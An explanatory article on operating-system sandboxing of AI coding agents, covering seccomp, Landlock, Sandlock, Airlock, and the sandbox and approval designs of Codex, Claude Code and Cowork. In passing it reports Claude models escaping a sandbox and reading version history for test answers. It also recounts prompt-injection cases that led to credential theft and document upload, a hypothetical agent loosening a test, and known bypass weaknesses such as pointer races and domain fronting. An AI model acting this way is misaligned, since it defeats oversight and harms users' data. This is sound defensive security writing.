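# Sandboxing agent commands with operating-system isolation: what it protects and what it leaves undecided

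## What a sandbox controls, and the decision it does not make

Sandboxing means running a program in an environment where it can reach only what a policy allows, such as certain files and one or two network addresses. The practice is much older than language models, but AI agents have given it a new use because they run programs that nobody has read. An *agent* is a language model running in a loop that chooses actions, such as shell commands (typed instructions to a computer), and reads their results. A programmer who asks an agent to fix some software may set off a hundred commands in ten minutes and look at none of them. By default, those commands run with the programmer's own permissions, so any of them could delete the home directory or upload a file of passwords.

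Operating systems can prevent that kind of accident fairly well, but the programmer still has to determine whether the repaired software works and whether to ship it.

### From text to system call

A language model only produces text. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how OpenAI's hosted service acts on that text. The model proposes a command but cannot execute it. An ordinary program around the model, called an orchestrator or *harness*, forwards the command to an isolated container and puts the output into the model's next prompt. This repeats until the model answers without proposing another command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reproduces one such proposal from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This short record, which has no effect until the harness acts on it, contains the name of a tool (`shell`), a command (`cat README.md`, which prints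 a file) and the directory to run it in.

When the harness acts, the operating system starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. A process can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the *kernel* to read a disk or send a network packet. The kernel is the core of the operating system and carries out every file, network and process operation for programs. Each request to the kernel is a *system call*, which Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Printing a file takes a few system calls to open it, read it and write out its contents. A command that runs a project's tests may make many thousands of calls and start dozens of other processes, some running downloaded code that neither the programmer nor the model has seen.

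Before a command runs, a line in the prompt can tell the model to stay inside the project, or the harness can inspect the command and refuse it if it looks suspicious. But the text of a command often doesn't show what the process will do (`make test` runs whatever the project's makefile contains), and a check in one tool does not apply to the others. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that a file write refused by the file-editing tool succeeded when the agent used the shell.

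The kernel enforces a sandbox's limits, so they do not depend on the model's cooperation. A program must make a system call to open a file, whether the model chose the program or a script four levels down started it. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) documents a Linux feature that lets an unprivileged process restrict its own access to files and, in newer versions, to network ports. Every process it later creates inherits the restrictions, and these processes can add restrictions but cannot lift them. Files that a process opened before it restricted itself stay open to it, so the restriction has to come early. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the same principle. The user defines which files and network domains commands may access, and the operating system enforces those limits on every shell command and its child processes (Anthropic, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*).

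Landlock is one of several parts used to build a sandbox. *Seccomp* filters the system calls that a process may make. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that this filtering "isn't a sandbox" by itself, only a tool for people who build them. A *namespace* gives a process its own view of files, processes or network. A *virtual machine* simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the *host*, meaning the machine and programs outside the sandbox. Agent products tend to combine these parts into similar policies, which let the agent write in one directory, its *workspace*, and contact a short list of network destinations, its *egress allowlist*.

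### Two ideas from the early 1970s

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. The program can leave the data in a file that its owner collects later, which Lampson called a storage channel. It can encode a few bits in the bill, which he called a legitimate channel. It can also vary its use of the disk so that another program on the same machine can read a message from the slowdowns. He called this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for carrying information. Forbidding the program to call any other program would close all these channels but make most programs useless, so Lampson proposed a weaker rule that any untrusted program the confined one calls must also be confined. The inheritance of kernel limits by child processes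 is a modern form of that rule.

The other idea, the *reference monitor*, comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because a checker that an attacker can alter gives no assurance. It must run every time, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. Anderson judged GCOS III, an operating system of the time, by these requirements. It suspended its memory checks while working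 on a user's behalf, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

Rules in a prompt meet none of the three requirements, as Li and colleagues point out. Kernel enforcement does well on the first two, because file and network operations pass through the kernel and a sandboxed process has no ordinary way to modify it. It does badly on size, because Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. Sandbox designers mostly trust the kernel and say so. The threat model of *Sandlock* (2026), a tool that confines agent code on Linux, assumes that the sandboxed process may run code influenced by an attacker, but excludes kernel vulnerabilities. A virtual machine reduces dependence on the host kernel, because an attacker who breaks the kernel inside the virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor.

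### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks of running agents by where the trouble starts.

- **The user.** Some users are malicious. More often, perhaps, someone runs a destructive command without understanding it, or asks the agent to get around a check that is in the way.
- **The model.** It takes a harmful action that no one requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox in order to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.
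- **An outside attacker.** The attack can be a conventional one on the software around the model, or a *prompt injection*: instructions hidden in material the agent reads, which redirect what it does. Injection works because the user's request and the contents of a downloaded file reach the model as one body of text, and the model has no dependable way to separate them.

Isolation is attractive because it can stop a harmful action without anyone having to work out who or what caused it. In February 2026, as an exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the legitimate user, a safety classifier had little to detect. A sandbox that kept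 the credentials out of reach or blocked the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft.

### What may the process touch, and what may others do with its output?

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, a small program that checks whether a function reads dates correctly. The agent edits both the function and the test, and deletes several other files that look like leftovers. It runs the tests, which now pass, and drafts a message to a colleague announcing the fix, with some lines from the error log pasted in. The sandbox lets the agent's commands write in the project directory, hides the rest of the programmer's files and blocks the network.

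| The agent's step | What the sandbox settles | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Edits two files | No file outside the project changed | Whether the edits repair the function or loosen the test |
| Deletes other files | Only project files could disappear | Whether anyone needed them |
| Runs the tests | The test code could not read private keys or contact a server | Whether a pass means that the bug is gone |
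| Drafts a message | The commands cannot send it themselves | Whether it is true, whether the log lines contain customer data, whether to send it |

The middle column describes *containment*, which means that a process and its descendants cannot read, write or contact anything the policy does not allow. The right-hand column covers two kinds of decision made afterwards. *Promotion* means accepting a sandboxed result, such as a file, a patch or a score, into the state that people and programs rely on. *Release* means letting an effect, such as a message, a network request or a publication, leave the sandbox for the outside world. Merging the date fix into the team's shared code and accepting the deletions are both promotion, while sending the message is release.

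Changes to files and effects on other parties deserve separate names because they differ in whether anyone can take them back. A change to files allows *staging*, which means the system holds the change without outside effect until a person or a program decides whether to accept it. If the change is rejected, the system discards it and nobody outside is affected. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a design for monitoring agents, describes an effect on another party as irreversible as soon as it goes out. Staging can delay a message to a colleague but cannot recall it once it is sent. If a held message is refused, the agent has to be told, or it will carry on as though the colleague had received it.

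Promotion is easy to overlook because in many setups nobody performs it. If the workspace is the programmer's real project directory, each edit takes effect as soon as the agent makes it, and any files it deletes are gone, even if the sandbox is never breached. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine, but Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised model could still damage anything in the folder the user shared. Bolin observes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it leaves on the machine, not its closing message.

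Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe that isolation protects the host but does not define which sandboxed outputs to promote or which effects to release. Their system, *Cordon*, holds back an agent's effects until it has checked the whole task.

A stricter sandbox policy can settle some questions about output. If the test file is read-only, the agent can't loosen the test, and if the network is blocked, it can't send a message. Where the policy can settle a question this way, it probably should. But someone has to write the policy before the commands exist, and its rules are about paths and addresses. A correct date function and a subtly wrong one can be written to the same file through the same system calls, with the same number of bytes. A seccomp filter can't inspect those bytes, because it can examine only the direct arguments of a call and not the memory they point to. A monitor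 that did read them would still need rules for how dates work to tell the two functions apart.

Chen and colleagues state this argument in general form. Let *H* be the full history of what an agent did, and π(*H*) the part of it that a mechanism observes. If *H* breaks the rules, another history *H′* follows them, and π(*H*) = π(*H′*), then the mechanism cannot reliably block *H* and allow *H′*. Better enforcement would not help, because the mechanism lacks the information needed to tell the two histories apart.

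The same limit applies to releasing data, even where the policy appears to cover it. An egress allowlist restricts only where data can be sent. An outside researcher reported a case to Anthropic in which instructions in a planted file led Claude Cowork to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account through an address on the allowlist. Anthropic concluded that the sandbox had "worked perfectly".

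Lampson anticipated part of this problem in 1973. He wrote that even with all unauthorized access blocked, a program could still leak its input or fail to "perform as advertised". He set the second problem aside because he knew of no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He took some comfort in the fact that incorrect output gives the customer evidence of the failure, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace. This is less reassuring with an agent, because the programmer would look first at the passing test, which the agent edited.

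## Sandlock: confining one command with seccomp and Landlock

Sandlock is an open-source research tool that runs a single command under a policy on an ordinary Linux machine. It needs no administrator rights, container or virtual machine. Its code comes to about 7,000 lines and uses most of the Linux features that matter for confining a process, so it makes a good specimen. Suppose the agent that is repairing the date function wants to run the project's tests with `pytest`, a common test runner. The harness could start it like this:

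`sandlock run -w /home/ana/project -r /usr -r /lib -- pytest`

The command may write in the project directory (`-w`) and read two system directories (`-r`), which hold Python and its libraries. It can't open Ana's other files. It also can't connect to anything over the network, because the policy lists no network destinations.

If a decision can be made before the command starts, such as whether it may write in `/home/ana/project`, Sandlock turns it into a fixed rule for the kernel. If the decision depends on a value that exists only while the command runs, such as the address it tries to contact, Sandlock sends it to a *supervisor*, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

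### From fork to exec

Linux starts a program in two steps. A process calls `fork`, which creates a copy of it, and the copy (the *child*) calls `exec`, which replaces the program it is running with a new one. Between these two calls the child still runs Sandlock's own trusted code, but any right it gives up stays lost after `exec`. Sandlock builds the whole sandbox in that gap. Its README file, which Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source software, reproduces, gives the order:

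1. The child moves into a process group of its own and, if the policy asks for it, changes directory.
2. It sets a flag called `no_new_privs`. A few programs, such as `sudo`, normally run with an administrator's rights whoever starts them. Once a process has set this flag, starting such a program gives it no extra rights.
3. It installs the Landlock rules.
4. It installs the seccomp filter and passes the parent a handle through which the supervisor will receive notifications.
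5. It waits until the parent reports that the supervisor is ready.
6. It closes every open file except its standard input, output and error streams.
7. It calls `exec`, and `pytest` begins.

The flag has to be set before the rules because the kernel requires it for any unprivileged process that installs a filter. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this keeps a filter from applying to a program with more privileges than the process that installed it. Otherwise a user could run `sudo` under a filter that makes chosen system calls fail, and perhaps cause it to misuse its privileges. The wait in step 5 ensures that `pytest` makes no call before the supervisor is ready to handle it. Step 6 is needed because Landlock does not restrict files a process has already opened. If the parent had Ana's password file open when it forked, the child would have it open too.

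### What a seccomp filter receives

A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs at each system call. Its entire input is a small record, which the Linux kernel source defines: the number of the call, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw 64-bit values. Its output is a verdict. There are eight, from the strictest to the most lenient:

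| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process without executing the call |
| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | Sends the thread a signal and skips the call |
| Errno | Skips the call and returns an error code |
| User notification | Suspends the call and passes it to a supervisor |
| Trace | Passes the call to a tracing program, such as a debugger |
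| Log | Executes the call and records it |
| Allow | Executes the call |

A process cannot remove a seccomp filter after installing it. It can add more filters, but the kernel applies the strictest result, so a later filter that returns "allow" cannot override an earlier one that returns "errno". Child processes inherit the filters, as they do Landlock's rules.

Some policies fit this design very well. To use the internet, a program first has to call `socket`, and the first argument of that call is the *address family*, a plain number. On Linux, 2 stands for the older internet protocol, 10 for the newer one, and 1 for connections between programs on the same machine. A filter that blocks internet sockets and leaves local ones alone looks roughly like this:

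- If the architecture is not 64-bit x86, kill the process.
- If the call number is 41 (`socket`) and the first argument is 2 or 10, return "permission denied".
- Otherwise, allow the call.

The first line is needed because a 64-bit x86 machine can usually also run 32-bit programs, which number system calls differently. In their numbering, 41 duplicates a file handle and `socket` has another number, so a 32-bit program could bypass a filter that skipped the check. The kernel documentation calls omitting this check the biggest pitfall in writing filters.

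File paths don't fit at all. A program opens a file with `openat`, and these are the values a filter might receive for two quite different requests:

| Request | First argument | Second argument | Third argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's README | −100 | 0x7ffd3c10a2b0 | 0 |
| Read Ana's private login key | −100 | 0x7ffd3c10a2b0 | 0 |

The −100 means that a relative path starts from the current directory, and the 0 means "open for reading". The second argument is a *pointer*, the location in the program's memory where the text of the path begins. The program can store either path at that location, so no filter can permit one request and refuse the other. (It could refuse every attempt to open a file for writing, since that shows in the third argument, but `pytest` would not get far.)

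Linux deliberately prevents seccomp filters from following pointers. If a filter could read a file path and approve it, another thread in the same program could overwrite the path before the kernel used it, and the kernel would open a file that the filter hadn't approved. This is called a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race. A filter that examines only the numbers passed in the call avoids this race, because the program can't change them once the call has begun.

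Docker, the best-known container tool, shows how much a filter can block by checking only call numbers and numeric arguments. Docker describes its default seccomp profile as an allowlist, which returns an error for any call it doesn't permit. The profile blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls, including those that load kernel modules, set the clock or reboot the machine. It also refuses `socket` for two unusual address families, one of which let attackers raise their privileges inside a container through the kernel's cryptography interface. Some older architectures can also create sockets through `socketcall`, a combined call that keeps its real arguments in memory. A filter can't check the address family there, so Docker blocks `socketcall` completely.

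Unlike Docker's allowlist, Sandlock's filter is a denylist. It lists calls to refuse or send to the supervisor and lets the rest proceed. The two approaches might refuse much the same calls on any one kernel, but when Linux gains a new call, a denylist permits it until somebody lists it, while an allowlist refuses it by default. Docker's choice seems more cautious. Sandlock's list can be short because Landlock already handles files, network ports and communication between processes.

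### How Landlock handles paths

A Landlock file rule lists the actions permitted in a directory and everything beneath it. The process that installs the rule opens the directory and gives the kernel the open handle, so the rule contains no path text to tamper with. When `pytest` later opens a file, the kernel follows the path to the actual file and checks whether a rule on a directory above it permits the action. An attacker can't get around this check by changing the path in memory at the last moment, because the kernel checks the same file it is about to open. A symbolic link from the project directory to the private key fails for the same reason.

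Every set of rules lists the kinds of action it handles. The kernel refuses any action of those kinds unless a rule permits it. For `pytest`, the rules would permit reading and executing under `/usr` and `/lib`, and also writing, creating and deleting under `/home/ana/project`. If the process adds a second set of rules later, an action has to satisfy both.

Salaün's documentation lists several system calls that Landlock can't yet restrict, including `stat`, which reports a file's size and dates, and `chmod`, which changes its permissions. A process that can't read the private key may still find out that the key exists and how long it is. With Landlock alone, it could also change the permissions of Ana's other files. Landlock's network rules restrict ports but not hosts, so a rule that opens port 443 opens it for nearly every website.

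Coverage also depends on the kernel version. According to a timeline from Landlock (2025), Linux 5.13 added file rules, 6.7 added rules for TCP ports, and 6.12 added limits on signals and one kind of local socket. Sandlock's developers tested it on a kernel that predates the UDP rules, so Sandlock sends UDP traffic through its supervisor.

Salaün advises developers to enforce whichever Landlock restrictions the running kernel supports and skip the rest. Sandlock instead requires the Landlock version from Linux 6.12 and refuses to start on anything older. Salaün's advice suits an image viewer that restricts itself as a precaution, because some restrictions are better than none. Sandlock's stricter policy suits a harness, which may decide to run a command only because it expects a sandbox, so a silently weaker sandbox would make that decision wrong.

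### Calls that go to the supervisor

Port rules can't limit a command to a single host. A seccomp filter can't do this on its own either, because `connect` passes its destination by pointer and the filter can't read what the pointer refers to. For calls like this, the filter returns the user-notification verdict, which passes the call to the supervisor. *seccomp_unotify(2)* in the Linux man-pages describes the exchange.

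The kernel suspends the calling thread and sends the supervisor a notification containing the call's number and arguments, the thread's ID and a one-time code. Since the supervisor is an ordinary process, it can read the data a pointer argument refers to in the suspended program's memory. It must then check with the kernel that the one-time code is still valid, because the original thread may have died and another may have received its ID, in which case the supervisor has read the wrong program's memory. Finally, the supervisor either supplies a result, which the kernel passes to the program as though the call had taken place, or tells the kernel to continue with the call.

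The race returns when the supervisor answers "continue". For example, a thread of `pytest` tries to open the project's README, and the supervisor reads the path and approves the call. Before the kernel reads the path itself, another thread overwrites it with the path of the private key, so the kernel opens the key. The Linux man-pages manual warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions".

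Sandlock uses it for exactly that, but avoids the race in a different way for each sort of call:

- **Connections.** The supervisor never answers "continue". It copies the destination once, checks the copy, obtains a duplicate of the program's socket and makes the connection itself, using the address it checked. It also looks up each permitted hostname once, at the start, so whoever controls the name can't redirect it to another machine halfway through.
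- **File paths.** They stay in Landlock. Code that makes decisions at run time never receives a path to judge, although it can add a restriction for the kernel to enforce.
- **New programs.** The supervisor can't call `exec` for somebody else, because the process has to replace itself. So before it reads the new program's arguments, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could alter them. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the `exec`.

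The last of these is a lot of work for a list of arguments, and it can't stop a hostile program, which could copy the download tool `curl` under another name. It is useful for detecting which phase a task has reached. Installing packages requires the network but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't, so a few lines of Python attached to the sandbox can detect that the test runner is starting and withdraw network access for the rest of the run. The kernel and the supervisor then enforce the tighter policy, whatever the program is called.

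A list of permitted hosts can't stop an upload to an attacker's account on one of them, as the Claude Cowork case showed. Sandlock can also route web requests through a local proxy and permit only certain methods and addresses on a host, for example reading pages but not posting to them. Nearly all web traffic is encrypted, and Sandlock can filter encrypted requests this way only if the sandboxed program accepts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt them. Otherwise, the supervisor checks only the destination.

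### OpenShell and Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work in OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime for agents. A small program, the *broker*, runs beside the agent in the sandbox. It uses Landlock to limit file paths and seccomp to catch every socket call, which it forwards to a supervisor that typically runs in a separate container. The supervisor checks the policy, opens the real connection and adds the necessary passwords or keys, so the agent can use a service without holding its credentials. An outer barrier blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

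If the two containers share a kernel, an agent that takes over the kernel also takes over the supervisor. The same is true of Sandlock, whose supervisor runs in the process that launched the command. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock after agents had escaped from several sandboxes. It runs the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, and the processor protects each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host. The agent's machine cannot use a disk or network connection independently, so its requests for files and connections go to the supervisor's machine, which checks and logs them. The policy should therefore hold even if the agent fully controls its own kernel.

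In a prototype of Airlock on a development board, the extra protection reduced network throughput by 51–70% compared with running the agent and supervisor in one virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues think this would barely affect typical agent tasks. They also state that Airlock's guarantees exclude the "semantic correctness of agent outputs" and the misuse of services that the policy permits. Airlock is about as strong a boundary as anyone has proposed for an agent, but like Sandlock, it doesn't check whether the date function works.

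### The guarantee as a formula

Containment is precise enough to write down. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, train a language model to solve tasks by typing shell commands, and they need somewhere safe to run what it types. Their sandbox resembles Sandlock in using Landlock for files, but it cuts off the network with a namespace that has no outside connection. Let *P* be the process and all its descendants, *W* the working directory, *R* a fixed list of system paths and *T* a time limit. The sandbox is meant to guarantee that

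- writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*
- reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*
- net(*P*) = ∅
- wall(*P*) ≤ *T*

*P* writes only inside *W*, reads only inside *W* and the listed paths, contacts nothing over the network, and runs for no longer than *T*, which was ten seconds in the experiments. A Sandlock policy has the same form, but replaces the empty set with a list of permitted network destinations.

Turning the formula into kernel rules is harder than it looks. Su and Wen list the rights for *W* as reading, executing, writing, creating and removing. They omit truncation (cutting a file short), which Landlock treats as a separate right. Salaün strongly recommends always specifying it together with writing. If the rules don't handle truncation, a process can empty a file outside *W*, because Landlock doesn't count truncating as writing. If the rules handle truncation but don't grant it inside *W*, many programs can't overwrite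 their own files there.

Even if the implementation is perfect, the formula treats *W* only as a place and has no term for what *P* writes there. An agent satisfies all four conditions whether it repairs the date function, loosens the test until the broken function passes, or deletes every file in the project. Su and Wen evidently anticipated the deletion case, because a separate filter rejects commands that match known patterns of recursive deletion before they reach the sandbox. That filter examines only the command's text, so a script that deletes files one at a time would probably get through.

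The training also requires judging whether the model solved its task, and this judgment too comes from outside the sandbox. A scoring program compares the model's answer, or the files it leaves in *W*, with a reference solution. Su and Wen can do this because their tasks come with solutions. Ana has no reference solution, because a correct date function is what she needs the agent to produce.

### Commit, abort or keep

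So far `pytest` has been writing directly into Ana's project, but Sandlock can also stage the changes with a technique called *copy-on-write*. The supervisor intercepts file operations and diverts every write to a separate upper directory, so the original files stay unchanged for everyone else. When the program reads a file, it gets the changed version if there is one and the original otherwise. When it lists a directory, Sandlock merges the contents of the upper directory and the original. A second version does the same inside a special file system, BranchFS, so that each operation doesn't have to go through the supervisor.

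When the command ends, Sandlock can do one of three things with the upper directory. *Commit* merges the changes into the real project, *abort* discards them, and *keep* leaves them in place for someone to inspect.

The policy, or the program that embeds Sandlock, determines what happens to the command's changes when it ends. By default, Sandlock commits them on exit and aborts on an error, according to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. This is a reasonable default for a build that might crash halfway and leave unfinished files behind. It is a weak test of whether to accept an agent's work, because the confined command itself determines whether it ends in success. In the date example, the agent loosens the test, `pytest` finds no failures and exits normally, and Sandlock commits the loosened test along with any other changes. If a genuine repair breaks an unrelated test, the command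 ends in an error and Sandlock discards the repair.

Sandlock also has a dry-run mode that runs the command, lists the files it added, modified or deleted, and then discards the changes. Ana would see the deletions in her project before losing any files. But if she then runs the command again to get the changes, the second run may behave differently. Sandlock can reduce this risk by freezing the clock and fixing the random numbers, though a download may still return something new. It is safer to keep the first run's changes for her to review, because she then accepts the same changes she reviewed.

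### What the tests measured

Sandlock's developers tested it on one machine with a six-core AMD processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They first ran ten checks of whether the sandbox permits and refuses what its policy requires, and all ten passed. Four covered reading and writing inside and outside the permitted directories, and two covered connections to a listed and an unlisted host. Two more tested whether, in a pair of commands joined in sequence, only the command with permission could read a private directory. The last two tested whether the sandbox enforced limits of four processes and 64 MB of memory.

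These checks show that the pieces work together when a program makes a straightforward attempt to break a rule, but they don't test whether an attacker could get around the sandbox. For instance, a design like this is most likely to fail at the race over pointers, and none of the checks tests that. Only the argument above supports the claim that Sandlock survives it.

The performance tests compare programs running under Sandlock with the same programs running unconfined and in Docker. The heavy workload was Redis, an in-memory database, handling 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients.

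| Measurement (medians) | Unconfined | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start and finish a trivial command | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times Sandlock's |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of unconfined |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | about 76% of unconfined |
| Network round trip, supervised in Sandlock | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The roughly 5 ms of added startup time is probably the most useful result for agents, which run many short commands. The delay is short enough for a harness to give every command a fresh sandbox with its own policy. The Redis figures come from Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel checks without involving the supervisor. They show that kernel rules add almost no overhead, but they don't cover rules that need the supervisor.

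The last row shows that supervision nearly triples the time for a small message and its reply. The added 35 millionths of a second is negligible for an agent that waits between a tenth of a second and ten seconds for a language model, but a test suite that exchanges a million small messages with a local database would take more than half a minute longer. *Sandlock* gives no timing for file operations under copy-on-write. A slowdown seems most likely there, because a build that opens thousands of files sends a great many calls through the supervisor.

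### Where Sandlock's protection ends

Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws, side channels such as Lampson's disk slowdowns, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Its memory limit counts only memory requested through certain system calls, so it misses a few kinds of growth. The developers consider this adequate for buggy code, but recommend a lightweight virtual machine for running programs from hostile strangers side by side.

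Sandlock captures a command's file changes so that it can discard them on abort, but it has no equivalent for network requests. If a command uploads a report to a permitted server and then crashes, Sandlock restores the project directory, but the server still has the report. The developers suggest holding outgoing web requests in the proxy until the host commits the file changes. This would work only when the program can continue without a reply. A command that needs the server's first response to compose its second request would hang.

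An agent's task can run as several sandboxed stages, each passing its output to the next. This is a sensible defense against prompt injection, which does the most damage when a single process reads untrusted text, can read private data and can send messages out. Separate sandboxes can deny private files to the stage that reads a suspicious web page, and deny network access to the stage that reads private files. The remaining limit is that Sandlock only enforces this division, so whoever designs the pipeline has to divide the task correctly.

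Sandlock does not check what flows through the connection. One pattern in the README has a *planner* that writes shell commands without access to the data, and an *executor* that can read the data but has no network access and runs whatever the planner sends. A planner that follows an injected instruction can't open private files itself. But because the executor runs its commands, the planner can still choose which files the executor reads and what it prints.

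## Codex, Claude Code and Claude Cowork: boundaries combined with approvals

Sandlock users write the policy before a command starts. The makers of commercial agents can't expect this of their users, because few know in advance which directories and servers a task will need. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code therefore combine an operating-system boundary with a way to approve exceptions while the agent works. Claude Cowork relies more on a fixed boundary, because most office workers can't judge a shell command.

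### Codex

Two separate settings govern Codex on a user's own machine, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026. The *sandbox mode* determines what commands can do, and the *approval policy* determines when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists the common values:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | `read-only` | Codex can inspect files but not change them |
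| | `workspace-write` | Codex can also edit files and run routine commands in the workspace |
| | `danger-full-access` | No sandbox |
| Approval policy | `untrusted` | Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set |
| | `on-request` | Codex asks when it needs to cross the boundary |
| | `never` | Codex doesn't ask |

The `never` policy grants no extra access. If a command needs the network and the sandbox blocks it, the command fails and Codex has to continue without it. The risky combination is `never` with `danger-full-access`, which removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

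In a folder under version control (a system such as Git that keeps earlier versions of files), Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`. In other folders it recommends `read-only`, presumably because there would be no earlier version to restore after a bad edit. In both cases, commands have no network access unless the user turns it on. Access is then unrestricted unless the user also sets up a proxy, a separate setting, to limit commands to a list of domains.

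On macOS, Codex confines commands with Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox framework. On Linux, it uses a seccomp filter and *bubblewrap*, a small tool that starts a command inside new namespaces so that it can access only chosen parts of the file system. The Linux sandbox also works in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows. For commands that run directly on Windows, OpenAI built its own sandbox because it found no suitable tool in the operating system. On every platform, child processes inherit the limits.

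The hosted version of Codex, which runs in OpenAI's containers, splits each task into two phases. In the first, setup scripts can download packages and use any passwords the user has configured. Codex then removes the passwords, and the agent starts work with the network off by default.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta in July 2026, that combines file and network rules in named profiles. A profile can leave a project writable but hide every file whose name ends in `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords.

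### Claude Code

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic added a sandbox in October 2025. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox was still off by default a year later, and users had to turn it on with `/sandbox`.

Once the sandbox is on, shell commands can write in the working directory and a temporary directory, and can read almost the whole computer. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to protect, so a command can read Ana's private login key unless she adds it to a list of forbidden paths. The list of permitted network domains starts empty.

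The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2. On Linux, a network namespace blocks direct connections to the outside, so a command can connect only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox on the same machine. The proxy checks the hostname of each connection, but it doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it relies on the hostname that the program supplies. A hostile program may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one behind the same web service, which is called domain fronting.

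On Linux, an optional seccomp filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Without the filter, a sandboxed command could use a socket to reach a program that may have much wider access. For example, anyone who can send requests to Docker's socket effectively controls the host.

If bubblewrap is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Sandlock refuses to start in that situation, and a user or administrator can make Claude Code do the same by setting `failIfUnavailable`. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so it runs commands unconfined there.

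The boundary also covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, under the product's own permission rules, so the file-reading tool may still be able to open a path that the sandbox blocks for shell commands. Li and colleagues found the reverse gap, where the shell could make an edit that the file tool had blocked.

### Claude Cowork

The default location for running Cowork's shell commands changed during 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* described a single design in which they ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. By October, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* listed Anthropic's servers as the default, with the local virtual machine kept for existing desktop installations. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks started on the device before October 6 still run locally.

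The local virtual machine runs Linux on the hypervisor built into macOS or Windows. Cowork mounts a folder that the user chooses, making it accessible inside the virtual machine. The mount can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. The virtual machine receives only a session token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's other logins.

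In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and the agent couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. When the agent itself reads or writes files, it now goes through an application's permission checks, as it does in Claude Code.

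A cloud session gets a new sandbox that Anthropic destroys when the session ends. All its outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, and its tokens expire within hours. The agent can access files on the user's computer only through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. This keeps the agent's code off the user's machine, but Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens.

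### How a blocked command becomes a request

Suppose the agent repairing the date function needs a time-zone package that isn't installed. With Codex's recommended settings, the installation would proceed like this:

1. The sandbox blocks the download because the network is off.
2. Codex asks for permission to run the command outside the sandbox.
3. Ana reads the request and approves it once, approves that kind of action for the session, or refuses.
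4. If she approves, the installer runs with access that the sandbox would have denied.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an alternative to step 3 that has a second Codex agent make the decision. The second agent reads the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their output, and the exact request. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex tells the first agent not to seek the same result through a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, interrupt the first agent's turn.

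OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the written policy stays the same. But each approval lets an action past the boundary. If *S* is the set of actions the sandbox permits and *A* is the set of outside actions a reviewer would approve, the agent can take any action in *S* ∪ *A*. The kernel enforces *S* the same way every time, while *A* depends on how a person or a model judges each request.

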